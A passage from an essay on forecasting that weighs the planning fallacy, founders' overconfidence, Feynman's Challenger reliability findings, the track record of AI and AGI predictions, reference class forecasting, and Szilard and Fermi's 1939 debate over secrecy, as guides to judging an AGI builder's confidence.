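Buehler and colleagues had other students talk aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for getting the work done, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about how earlier work had gone. In another experiment, the researchers asked some students to recall how close to the deadline they usually finished, but these students were still too optimistic. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to describe how they could end up finishing this assignment at their usual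 time. Seymour Fox also failed to apply past experience when he made his forecast for the textbook.

Removing the bias did not make the forecasts more accurate, though. The students were now too pessimistic about as often as too optimistic, and their forecasts were off by just as many days.

A biased forecast can still be informative. Students who predicted a late finish for their thesis tended to finish late, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times, where 1 is the maximum. An outsider who hears such a forecast should lengthen it rather than discard it. Outsiders are also biased, since people tended to overestimate how long somebody else would take.

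Buehler and colleagues mention a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. *Backward planning*, a later study of such forecasts, notes that researchers have since found the same tendency in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks.

### Good bets and exaggerated claims

Someone who backs a project that will probably fail is not necessarily overconfident, because success might pay enough to justify the risk. Six of the inventions in Astebro's sample had returns above 1,400%. A person who had invested in all 1,091 inventions would have earned an average return of 11.4%, which is higher than the return on a safe investment but lower than the long-run return on risky securities or early-stage venture capital. An inventor who knew the odds might still have gone ahead in the hope of having one of the top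 six.

This may be true of some inventors, but it doesn't fit what founders say. Somebody who knowingly takes a long shot might put their chances at one in ten, but the owners in the 1985 survey put theirs at eight in ten. It also doesn't explain Camerer and Lovallo's original result, because the same people could win the same prizes in the rounds that depended on chance, and a taste for gambling would have drawn them into those rounds too. *Skewness seeking* (2015) tested the idea more directly by offering lotteries to students and executives. Both groups took more risk when a lottery offered a small chance of a large prize, but the experiment found no sign that they liked risk for its own sake. Optimism helped explain their choices, as did a tendency to treat different probabilities as if they were much the same.

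*Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship* (Astebro, Herz and colleagues, 2015) reviews the evidence on why people start businesses and stick with them. It concludes that attitudes to risk, overconfidence and rewards other than money each explain some of it, and that there is little evidence of a "smoking gun". It is therefore risky to infer what builders believe from how hard they work. Some people would try to build AGI even if they put their chance of success at one in a hundred, because they find the problem fascinating.

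Students in a study by Buehler and colleagues seem to have believed their overoptimistic forecasts, rather than exaggerating their confidence. Some were told that the researchers would compare their forecasts with what happened, and others were told only that the study was about student activities. Both groups were equally optimistic. On average, the students were 74% sure of finishing their academic projects on time, but they finished 37% of them on time.

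But students have little to gain by misleading a psychologist, while a founder can lose a round of funding by being candid. Paying people for accurate predictions reduces the planning fallacy, and paying them to finish quickly makes it worse, according to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*. Companies racing to build AGI have an incentive to finish quickly.

### Confidence that nothing will go wrong

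The founders, inventors and students were estimating their chances of getting something done, whereas an engineer who says a machine is safe is estimating the chance that something won't happen. The best-known misjudgment of this kind involved the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, which investigated the disaster, and wrote an appendix to its report.

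Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. He also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines alone would cause a mission to fail:

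| Source of the estimate | Chance of failure per mission | Expected failures in 10,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 33 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 100 to 200 |

Feynman made his own rough estimate from the engines' record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three failures came in the second half, after engineers had fixed many of the early faults. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one new surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so that is one surprise in 500 missions for each engine, not counting known problems that engineers had not solved.

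For the booster rockets, NASA's range safety officer had looked at nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew and argued that, because the shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

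The managers could point to 24 safe flights before Challenger's last one, but these were very little evidence for their figure of a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per flight. A run of 24 safe flights would happen almost always if that figure were right, but it would also happen 79% of the time if the chance were 1 in 100. The likelihood ratio in favour of the managers' figure was therefore only about 1.3.

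There had been warning signs on some of those safe flights. Hot gas had eaten into the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, damage the rings were not designed to withstand. In one case the damage reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared it to a new bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The design has failed even though the bridge is still standing. He found that standards had slipped for the engines too. The original rule allowed a part to run for a given time only if two samples had lasted twice as long. For certain turbine blades, NASA replaced it with a limit of 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had first found cracks.

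Feynman did, however, think very highly of how NASA checked the shuttle's software. A separate group tested each new version as a customer would, looking for faults, and everyone took an error at that stage very seriously.

The shuttle programme ended in 2011 with two shuttles lost in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been exactly right, and less than one in a million on the managers' figure. Feynman could not tell whether the managers had exaggerated to keep their funding or sincerely believed their figure, though if they believed it, they had hardly been listening to their own engineers. We know about their estimate because of the disaster, so it can't show how often people who run dangerous projects are this wrong. But it shows that they can be wrong by a factor of a thousand even with a good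 record of similar machines available. People in the same organisation can also disagree by as much, so an outsider who hears that an AI company is confident in its safety should ask who in the company is confident.

### Two discounts with opposite effects

Suppose a builder thinks that a design has an 80% chance of working, and that if it works it has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives a 0.8% chance of catastrophe. An outsider who has read the studies of founders and inventors might cut the 80% to 10%. One who has read Feynman might raise the 1% to 10%. The figures are only for illustration, but the effects of the two corrections are very different:

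| | 1% chance of catastrophe if it works | 10% chance of catastrophe if it works |
|---|---|---|
| **80% chance of working** | 0.8% | 8% |
| **10% chance of working** | 0.1% | 1% |

Discounting the builder's confidence in the design's power makes the estimated danger eight times smaller, and discounting their confidence in its safety makes it ten times larger. Doing both gives an estimate of 1%, close to the builder's own. Someone who applies "builders are always overconfident" to only one of these beliefs can therefore get a much lower or much higher estimate, depending on which one they choose.

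How much to correct an estimate depends on the case. If the small-business owners really had a 40% chance of success, they overestimated it by a factor of two. An inventor who claimed an 80% chance of making their money back, when fewer than 3% do, would be overestimating it by a factor of nearly thirty. NASA's managers underestimated the risk of disaster by a factor of more than a thousand. An error that large was possible because their estimate, 1 in 100,000, was so close to zero, whereas an estimate of 80% can be too low by a factor of at most 1.25.

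A builder who overrates their own rank may think that no rival could find the same design, and so overestimate how much secrecy achieves. They may also think that rivals would be more careless, which gives them a reason to hurry and get there first.

Underestimating how long a design will take mostly changes when precautions are needed, because a design that arrives three years late is just as dangerous and other people have had three more years to prepare. But safety work runs late as well. A developer who sets aside two months for testing but needs four will be tempted to release the system before testing is finished. Feynman thought something similar had happened at NASA, where engineers often could not meet the original safety criteria in time for launch, so the criteria were relaxed.

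## The record of predictions by AI builders

AI researchers have been predicting human-level machines for about seventy years, so we can check many of their forecasts against what happened. Most of the famous ones are about the field as a whole and give a date by which someone will have built such a machine. A builder who hides a design is relying on a narrower prediction, that this particular design will work. A researcher who predicted in 1960 that AGI would arrive by 2030 may still be right, even if none of that researcher's own programs helped produce it.

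### What the founders of AI predicted

The best-known early forecasts were too optimistic, although people often make them sound worse than they were. Muehlhauser (2016) read many of them in the original for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told an audience that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in the "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for that, but he also made two smaller predictions, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics took seriously. A computer first beat a reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

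Simon's most quoted forecast dates from 1960, when he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services, so he may not have had AGI in mind. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1961, at age 33, that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He died in 2016. In 1967 he predicted that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed to him a forecast of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article was careless enough to give Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald".

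In 1962 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in about 1994 (give or take ten years), sixteen years later than his earlier date.

These men were unusual even in their own time. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50 years. Muehlhauser points out that most early publications contained no predictions about the speed of progress, and that the doubters may have had less reason to write. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the 1956 conference at which AI began, suggested in 1961 that tasks such as recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer.

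Simon, Minsky and their colleagues had working programs to be excited about, but they mistook a program that solved a simplified problem for a first stage of general intelligence. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called this the "first-step fallacy". Some of them had thought that anyone who fully understood great chess playing would fully understand human thought. Money was also a factor. Patrick Winston, an AI researcher quoted in the same article, recalled that when funding was hard to get, researchers found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration".

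By the late 1970s, the researchers still in the field had become more careful in their predictions. John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, said in 1977 that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs and that it would take "five to 500 years". A forecast that wide is hard to fault, but it gives almost no help in deciding whether to contain a prototype.

### Builders forecasting their own success

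Dated forecasts for a single design are harder to find, because collections of AI predictions mostly record when people expected AI to be achieved by anyone. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. It produced nothing close to a human mind and often appears in lists of failed AI predictions. Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of that decade was mostly about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. Some of these worked, including one that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. So the Fifth Generation is better evidence about ambitious national programmes than about confidence in AGI.

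Douglas Lenat's Cyc was closer to a lone design. Lenat set out in 1984 to give a computer common sense by having people write it down, rule by rule, and was still working on it when he died in 2023. Cyc never became generally intelligent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the clearest case because he made early forecasts about his own work and later took them back. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, recounts that in 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result. The institute he helped found, now MIRI, originally meant to build AGI quickly enough to prevent this. About two years later, he gave his own team a substantial chance of building AGI before 2010. He was about 20 when he made the first forecast, and he has since disowned everything he wrote in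 2001 or earlier. One of his defenders compared the criticism to digging up someone's high-school essays. That is a fair defence of his later views, but the early forecasts still belong in the record of builders, many of whom are also young and sure of themselves.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how he changed his mind about an AI he had proposed in 1997. Late in 2002, he saw what it would have done, so far as the proposal was coherent enough to have done anything. He resisted telling himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also refused to take comfort in never having written the code, since he had fully intended to. He mainly retracted his confidence in safety. He had believed that going ahead was the wisest course and had listed reasons to tolerate the risk, but he had never felt that the risk was real.

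He also explains why other builders rarely make such retractions. An AGI researcher with code gets respect, and one who says "I'm ready to write code, just give me the funding" gets some. One who says "I'm not ready" immediately loses status, because nothing then distinguishes that researcher from the billions of other people who don't know how to build AGI. If this is right, researchers with private doubts will tend to keep quiet or leave, and the public record will contain more confidence than researchers feel.

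### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet

For years, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the standard evidence that nobody can predict AGI. Two researchers at MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 from the literature. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave with 50% probability, or the median answer from a group of experts. For predictions of partial or superhuman AI, he used the date unchanged.

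The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But a popular answer was that AI was between 16 and 25 years away, given in 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper counted as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 it counted as non-expert (39%). A cynical explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the work sound important and far enough away that nobody will hold the forecaster to it. The researchers also tested a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found little support for it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

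The paper's most repeated finding, that experts did no better than amateurs, came from a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* reports that the public dataset has no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. It does have a column for how each person reached the prediction, and one option is "expert authority", which apparently means either an expert's unexplained intuition or a layman's reliance on experts. Exactly 62 predictions have that label. Ray Kurzweil, I.J. Good and three other people appear in both groups, so the study was partly comparing people with themselves. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel was among the non-experts, and the journalist who wrote the *Life* article was among the experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed there had been an error.

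Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Forecaster | Put AI 10 to 25 years away | Put AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

In very small samples, the people trying to build AGI expected it soonest. We would see this pattern if people who doubt that AGI is near seldom try to build it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* describes both this selection bias and a bias toward publishing optimistic predictions as plausible and substantial.

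The sample has other problems. Muehlhauser looked at a later version with 65 individual forecasts and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists seems to have gone into the original dataset as one prediction. Most respondents expected AI to take more than 20 years, so the dataset gives very little weight to the largest group of cautious experts from that period.

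Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed, and that these looked much like the ones still open. All 15 failed because nobody had built AGI by 2012, and forecasts of later dates could not have failed yet. The failures are therefore far from 15 independent tests of expert judgement. They show that early optimists about the field were wrong, but they provide almost no evidence about whether confident builders have better designs than doubtful ones.

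### Forecasts that were too cautious

More recently, the usual mistake has been the opposite one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting political events, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

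Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion in July. Todd expected faster AI progress than most, but he also underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had not expected a score that high until about 2030.

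Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a major open problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, made a much more optimistic forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

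Forecasters did much better when they had a recent trend to extend. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed predictions for 2025 from 421 people. They were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts came out like this:

| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
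| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 81% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

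The first three forecasts were close. Among the tests, forecasters were furthest off on Cybench. Judging by the reasons they gave, some felt that the test was hard and did not extend the trend, while others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. People who expected AGI before 2030 did no better than people who expected it later, so someone can be right about next year's test scores and still be wrong about AGI.

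Forecasters who extend a trend also have to choose which trend to extend. Progress sped up during 2024 and the faster pace lasted, but Todd says many of his early forecasts fell about halfway between the old pace and the new one because he didn't know which would continue.

Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the group AI Futures, described an unusually rapid route to superintelligence and included many numbers that could be checked. In February 2026, two of its creators calculated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*), and in July they raised the figure to about 75%. A change the scenario expected in 12 months would take about 18 months at the lower rate and 16 at the higher. Software repair went more slowly than they had expected,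 and revenue grew slightly faster. They were grading their own predictions, but they published all of them in a spreadsheet, so others can check the results.

### What the company leaders said in 2025

Most of the people in these surveys were observing AI rather than building it. The heads of the large AI companies are builders, and their statements about AI are largely forecasts about their own products. Todd judges them favourably, but their individual predictions had mixed results.

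In early 2025, according to Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI was "probably a handful of years away", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company was confident it knew how to build it. At the end of 2026, neither statement can be judged right or wrong. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected that within two or three years models would gradually become better than people at almost everything. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes a stronger version from him, in which AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That prediction can't be judged wrong until the end of 2027. But in 2023 he had said on a podcast that something very like AGI might be two or three years away, so his predicted date slipped by about two years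 between 2023 and 2025.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most publicized predictions about AI, and by September it had graded five of them. The one correct prediction was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which a Google DeepMind system did. Company leaders made three of the four incorrect predictions, all for 2025. Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce, and Amodei that AI would write 90% of code.

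I would not give much weight to a score of one out of five, because the site picks predictions for being high-profile, and its all-or-nothing grades don't show how late each one was. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That figure covers only one company, but there Amodei's forecast was less than a year late. Altman's failure is also debatable, unlike Musk's. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that general-purpose assistants struggled to attract users in 2025, while agents that write code were a quick commercial success.

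The leaders' critics had often made a different claim. Fortune (2025) reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought nobody would reach human-level AI just by making language models bigger, and that most academics in one survey agreed with him about the limits of current methods. A large jump in test scores doesn't refute that view, though it does refute the prediction that scores would stop rising.

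Other people inside these companies share their leaders' expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think that AI could take over four fifths or more of their present jobs by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The staff see more of the technology than the public does, and people with high expectations of AI have been more accurate over the last two years. But the staff also chose to work there, and they talk to each other all day, so their opinions are far from independent.

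### Measured trends and untested designs

Some sceptics have since admitted that they underestimated AI. A commenter who joined a 2019 LessWrong discussion about whether people exaggerate how soon AGI will come returned six years later to say they had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact. The commenter now thought that the boosters, whatever their incentives, had been right that people underrated AI, though "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what was coming. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Matthews makes a similar admission about acquaintances who had staked their careers on AI, which he had considered a bad bet.

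Confident skeptics have also made wrong predictions. Dan Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the record of a popular critic who said in November 2024 that Meta was dying. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2024 and by another 22% in 2025. Luu had reviewed well-known futurists in 2022 and found them generally wrong as well, so he was not setting out to defend optimists.

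One objection to trusting builders on the strength of this record is that a person who is always optimistic looks brilliant whenever progress speeds up. To learn whether company leaders can tell good prospects from bad ones, we would need cases in which they publicly expected little and were right, and there are hardly any. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, likewise list a shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. They also note that the median date in a large survey of experts moved 13 years closer in a single year, which suggests that the experts had little basis for their estimates.

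Still, the leaders' forecasts were specific enough that they could have been badly wrong, and most of what they predicted happened only moderately late. Unlike Simon and Minsky, leaders of large laboratories can measure how their models improve with more computing power and data, and they see unreleased models before anybody else does. Simon had a few impressive programs and no way to measure how far they were from general intelligence. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later examined five famous AI predictions and concluded that experts tend to be overconfident and that explicit models predict better than expert judgement.

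Armstrong and Sotala had earlier distinguished progress that comes from "grind", meaning a lot of money and hard work, from progress that needs a new insight. People can forecast grind fairly well, but insights are much harder to predict. In 2012 nobody could say when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though everyone knew exactly what they had to prove. With AGI, nobody even knew which insights were missing. Much of the recent progress in AI has looked like grind, but a lone designer with a new architecture is usually claiming an insight.

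A measured trend is reliable only for predicting what it measures. The few researchers who published dates for human-level AI in the 1970s and 1980s extended the growth of computing power until it matched their estimates for the brain. Computers did keep getting faster, but that trend could predict the date of human-level AI only if computing power were all it required. Likewise, the 421 forecasters were nearly right about several tests but wrong by a factor of two about revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on overall employment and economic output by now, even though AI's abilities grew faster than they expected.

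Money and plenty of data don't ensure that developers forecast their own products accurately. Elon Musk said in almost every year from 2015 to 2025 that Tesla's cars would drive themselves within about a year, though he had a large engineering team and many cars on the road.

The recent record is also almost entirely about confidence that designs will be powerful. In a forecast about danger, the 421 forecasters gave a 30% chance that during 2025 OpenAI would raise from medium to high its rating of the risk that its models could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised the rating that year. According to Epoch AI, many of the forecasters had not believed that a model could give much help to people without expertise. This is a single result, but it gives no support to a builder's claim that a powerful design will be harmless.

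The success of the large laboratories only slightly raises the chance that an unknown builder's untested design will produce AGI. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that somebody will build AGI within ten years, and assigns 99% of that chance to the large laboratories and their current methods. Spreading the remaining 0.4% evenly over, say, 400 unconventional designs gives each a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the events of 2026 persuade the outsider to double the 40% to 80%, each design's chance rises to 1 in 50,000. It rises by less if the same events also suggest that building AGI takes a very large data centre.

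## Choosing the reference class

The estimate of 1 in 100,000 came from counting an unconventional design as one of 400 similar ones. Comparing it with other things would have given a different starting figure, perhaps a much higher one. Reference class forecasting takes a starting figure from past cases, and the hardest part is deciding which cases to use.

People seldom look at past cases without prompting. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of earlier ones. Kahneman had already worked out a remedy with the psychologist Amos Tversky. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explain it with the example of a publisher who wants to know how many copies a book will sell:

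1. Choose a class of past cases. It might be books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels.
2. Find out how the results varied. Suppose books in the class sold 4,000 copies on average.
3. Guess where the new book falls. The publisher likes it and expects 12,000.
4. Estimate how reliable such guesses are. If the publisher can tell which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, a rough measure of reliability is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
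5. Keep that share of the distance from the average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

A publisher who did no better than chance would have a reliability of zero and should predict 4,000 for every book. Some later accounts reverse the last step. In *The outside view*, Collins quotes a version from a 2003 article by Lovallo and Kahneman that moves the guess 60% of the way to the average instead of 40%. Under that rule, a perfectly reliable forecaster would predict the average every time.

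Knowing the details of a case also narrows the range of likely results less than one would think. If the correlation between predictions and results is 0.4, the range for a particular book should still be 92% as wide as the range for its whole class.

### A tram in Edinburgh

Flyvbjerg, who studied the cost forecasts for the Channel Tunnel and other large projects, turned the method into a routine for governments. In *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), he collected past projects of each type and recorded how far they had gone over budget. Planners of a new project then add a percentage to their own estimate, with a larger percentage if they will accept less risk of an overrun.

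Consultants first used Flyvbjerg's figures in October 2004, when they reviewed the plans for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, bringing the total to about £320 million. But half of the 46 rail projects in his reference class had gone more than 40% over budget, and a fifth had gone more than 57% over. The consultants concluded that the city would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for a four-in-five chance.

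Edinburgh changed its plans afterwards, so these figures can't be compared directly with the final cost. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, put the tram project's cost overrun at 52% in real terms, within the range the older rail projects would suggest. The project team had at one stage claimed to be more than 95% certain of staying within budget.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles about the method and found generally favourable but mixed results. It improved the cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, but a study that followed a large Danish project for years found no improvement. For 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, it would have prevented some bad dams but also ruled out some worthwhile ones, without improving the portfolio's overall results. Project sponsors can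 also get round the method by submitting a lower estimate when they know somebody will add a percentage later.

### Three classes for one AGI design

Trams are an easy case because many cities have built them. Kahneman and Tversky thought some questions had hardly any relevant past cases, such as when somebody would find an effective cure for leukaemia. AGI seems to be such a question, since there are no finished AGIs to consult. Engineers who estimate the cost of fusion power plants have a similar problem, because nobody has built one. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a proposal to compare these plants with other projects that were just as new and complex. Lovallo and Kahneman gave similar advice to the managers of a chemical company planning a plant with a new process. Other plants with new processes may be a better guide than older plants that make the same chemical.

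Suppose a builder says that a design for AGI will work. An outsider could compare it with at least three classes.

One possible reference class is all past designs for AGI. Suppose there have been 200 of them and none worked. Because that record doesn't prove the chance of success is zero, statisticians sometimes add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives the next design a 1 in 202 chance of working, or about 0.5%. The 200 is a guess. With 50 designs the estimate would be about 2%, and with 2,000 it would be 0.05%. Nobody has a complete list, and designs that their builders abandoned without publishing are easy to leave out.

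Well-funded projects that extend a measured trend often reach their next target, if somewhat late. Suppose 70% of them do. That figure covers only the next target, and AGI may be several targets away. If it took five, each with an independent 70% chance, the chance of reaching AGI would be 17%.

One possible reference class is physical proposals that break no known law. The human brain is a physical object that does intellectual work, so it would be surprising if physics ruled out a machine that could do the same. An outsider might put the probability that such a machine is possible at 90%.

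These figures are only illustrative, but they show how much depends on the choice. The last column adds the builder's confidence, using the likelihood ratio of 1.5 from the earlier example:

| Reference class | Starting figure | With a confident builder |
|---|---|---|
| Past AGI designs, none of 200 successful | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Well-funded projects, five targets in a row | 17% | 23% |
| Well-funded projects, next target only | 70% | 78% |
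| Proposals that break no known law | 90% | 93% |

The highest starting figure is about 180 times the lowest, while the builder's confidence makes little difference to any of them. Much of the gap arises because the classes correspond to different questions. We can learn from physics that some machine could do the job, but a builder who hides a design needs to know whether that particular design will work. Fusion power, for example, breaks no known physical law, yet people have been working on it for decades.

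An outsider can average across reference classes instead of choosing one. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the design belongs with the past failures, which gives it a 0.5% chance of working, and a 10% chance that it belongs with the better projects, which gives it a 70% chance. The average is about 7.5%, and almost all of that comes from the favourable class. If the chance of its belonging with the better projects were only 1%, the average would be 1.2%. The builder and the outsider would therefore do better to argue about the evidence for putting the design in the favourable class. Such evidence might include small versions of the design improving steadily and predictably as the builder gave them more computing power.

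### Szilard, Fermi and Rabi

People who distrust low base rates often cite the physicist Leo Szilard. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) recalls reading in September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed industrial-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". As Szilard was crossing a London street, it occurred to him that an atom of some element might split when struck by a neutron (an uncharged particle from an atom's nucleus) and release two more. Those could split other atoms, so a large enough mass of the element would sustain a chain reaction.

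Szilard's first candidate for a chain reaction was beryllium. The published atomic masses implied that it could break up, but the figure for helium was wrong, and beryllium is stable. Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty, because that was the only way to keep it secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history of these events, reports that leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable. They were right about the mechanisms he had in mind then.

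In January 1939, Szilard heard that scientists in Europe had split uranium. He wanted physicists to keep further work on fission secret, and his friend Isidor Rabi raised this with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to his office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons, in which case a chain reaction might be possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote.

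"Well, ten per cent," said Fermi.

Rabi told him that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". Rabi said he would get excited if he had pneumonia and his doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying.

Szilard later said that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative. To Fermi that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming there would be one and taking precautions.

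### The attempt to withhold the results

At the start of February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group of nuclear physicists in Paris, that they might need to stop publishing on the subject and that he would send a cable if so. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. When no cable came, Joliot's group assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea and published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

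By the middle of March the Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The physicists were finishing their papers on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. They sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then urged Fermi to hold them back. Fermi thought publication was a basic part of scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait.

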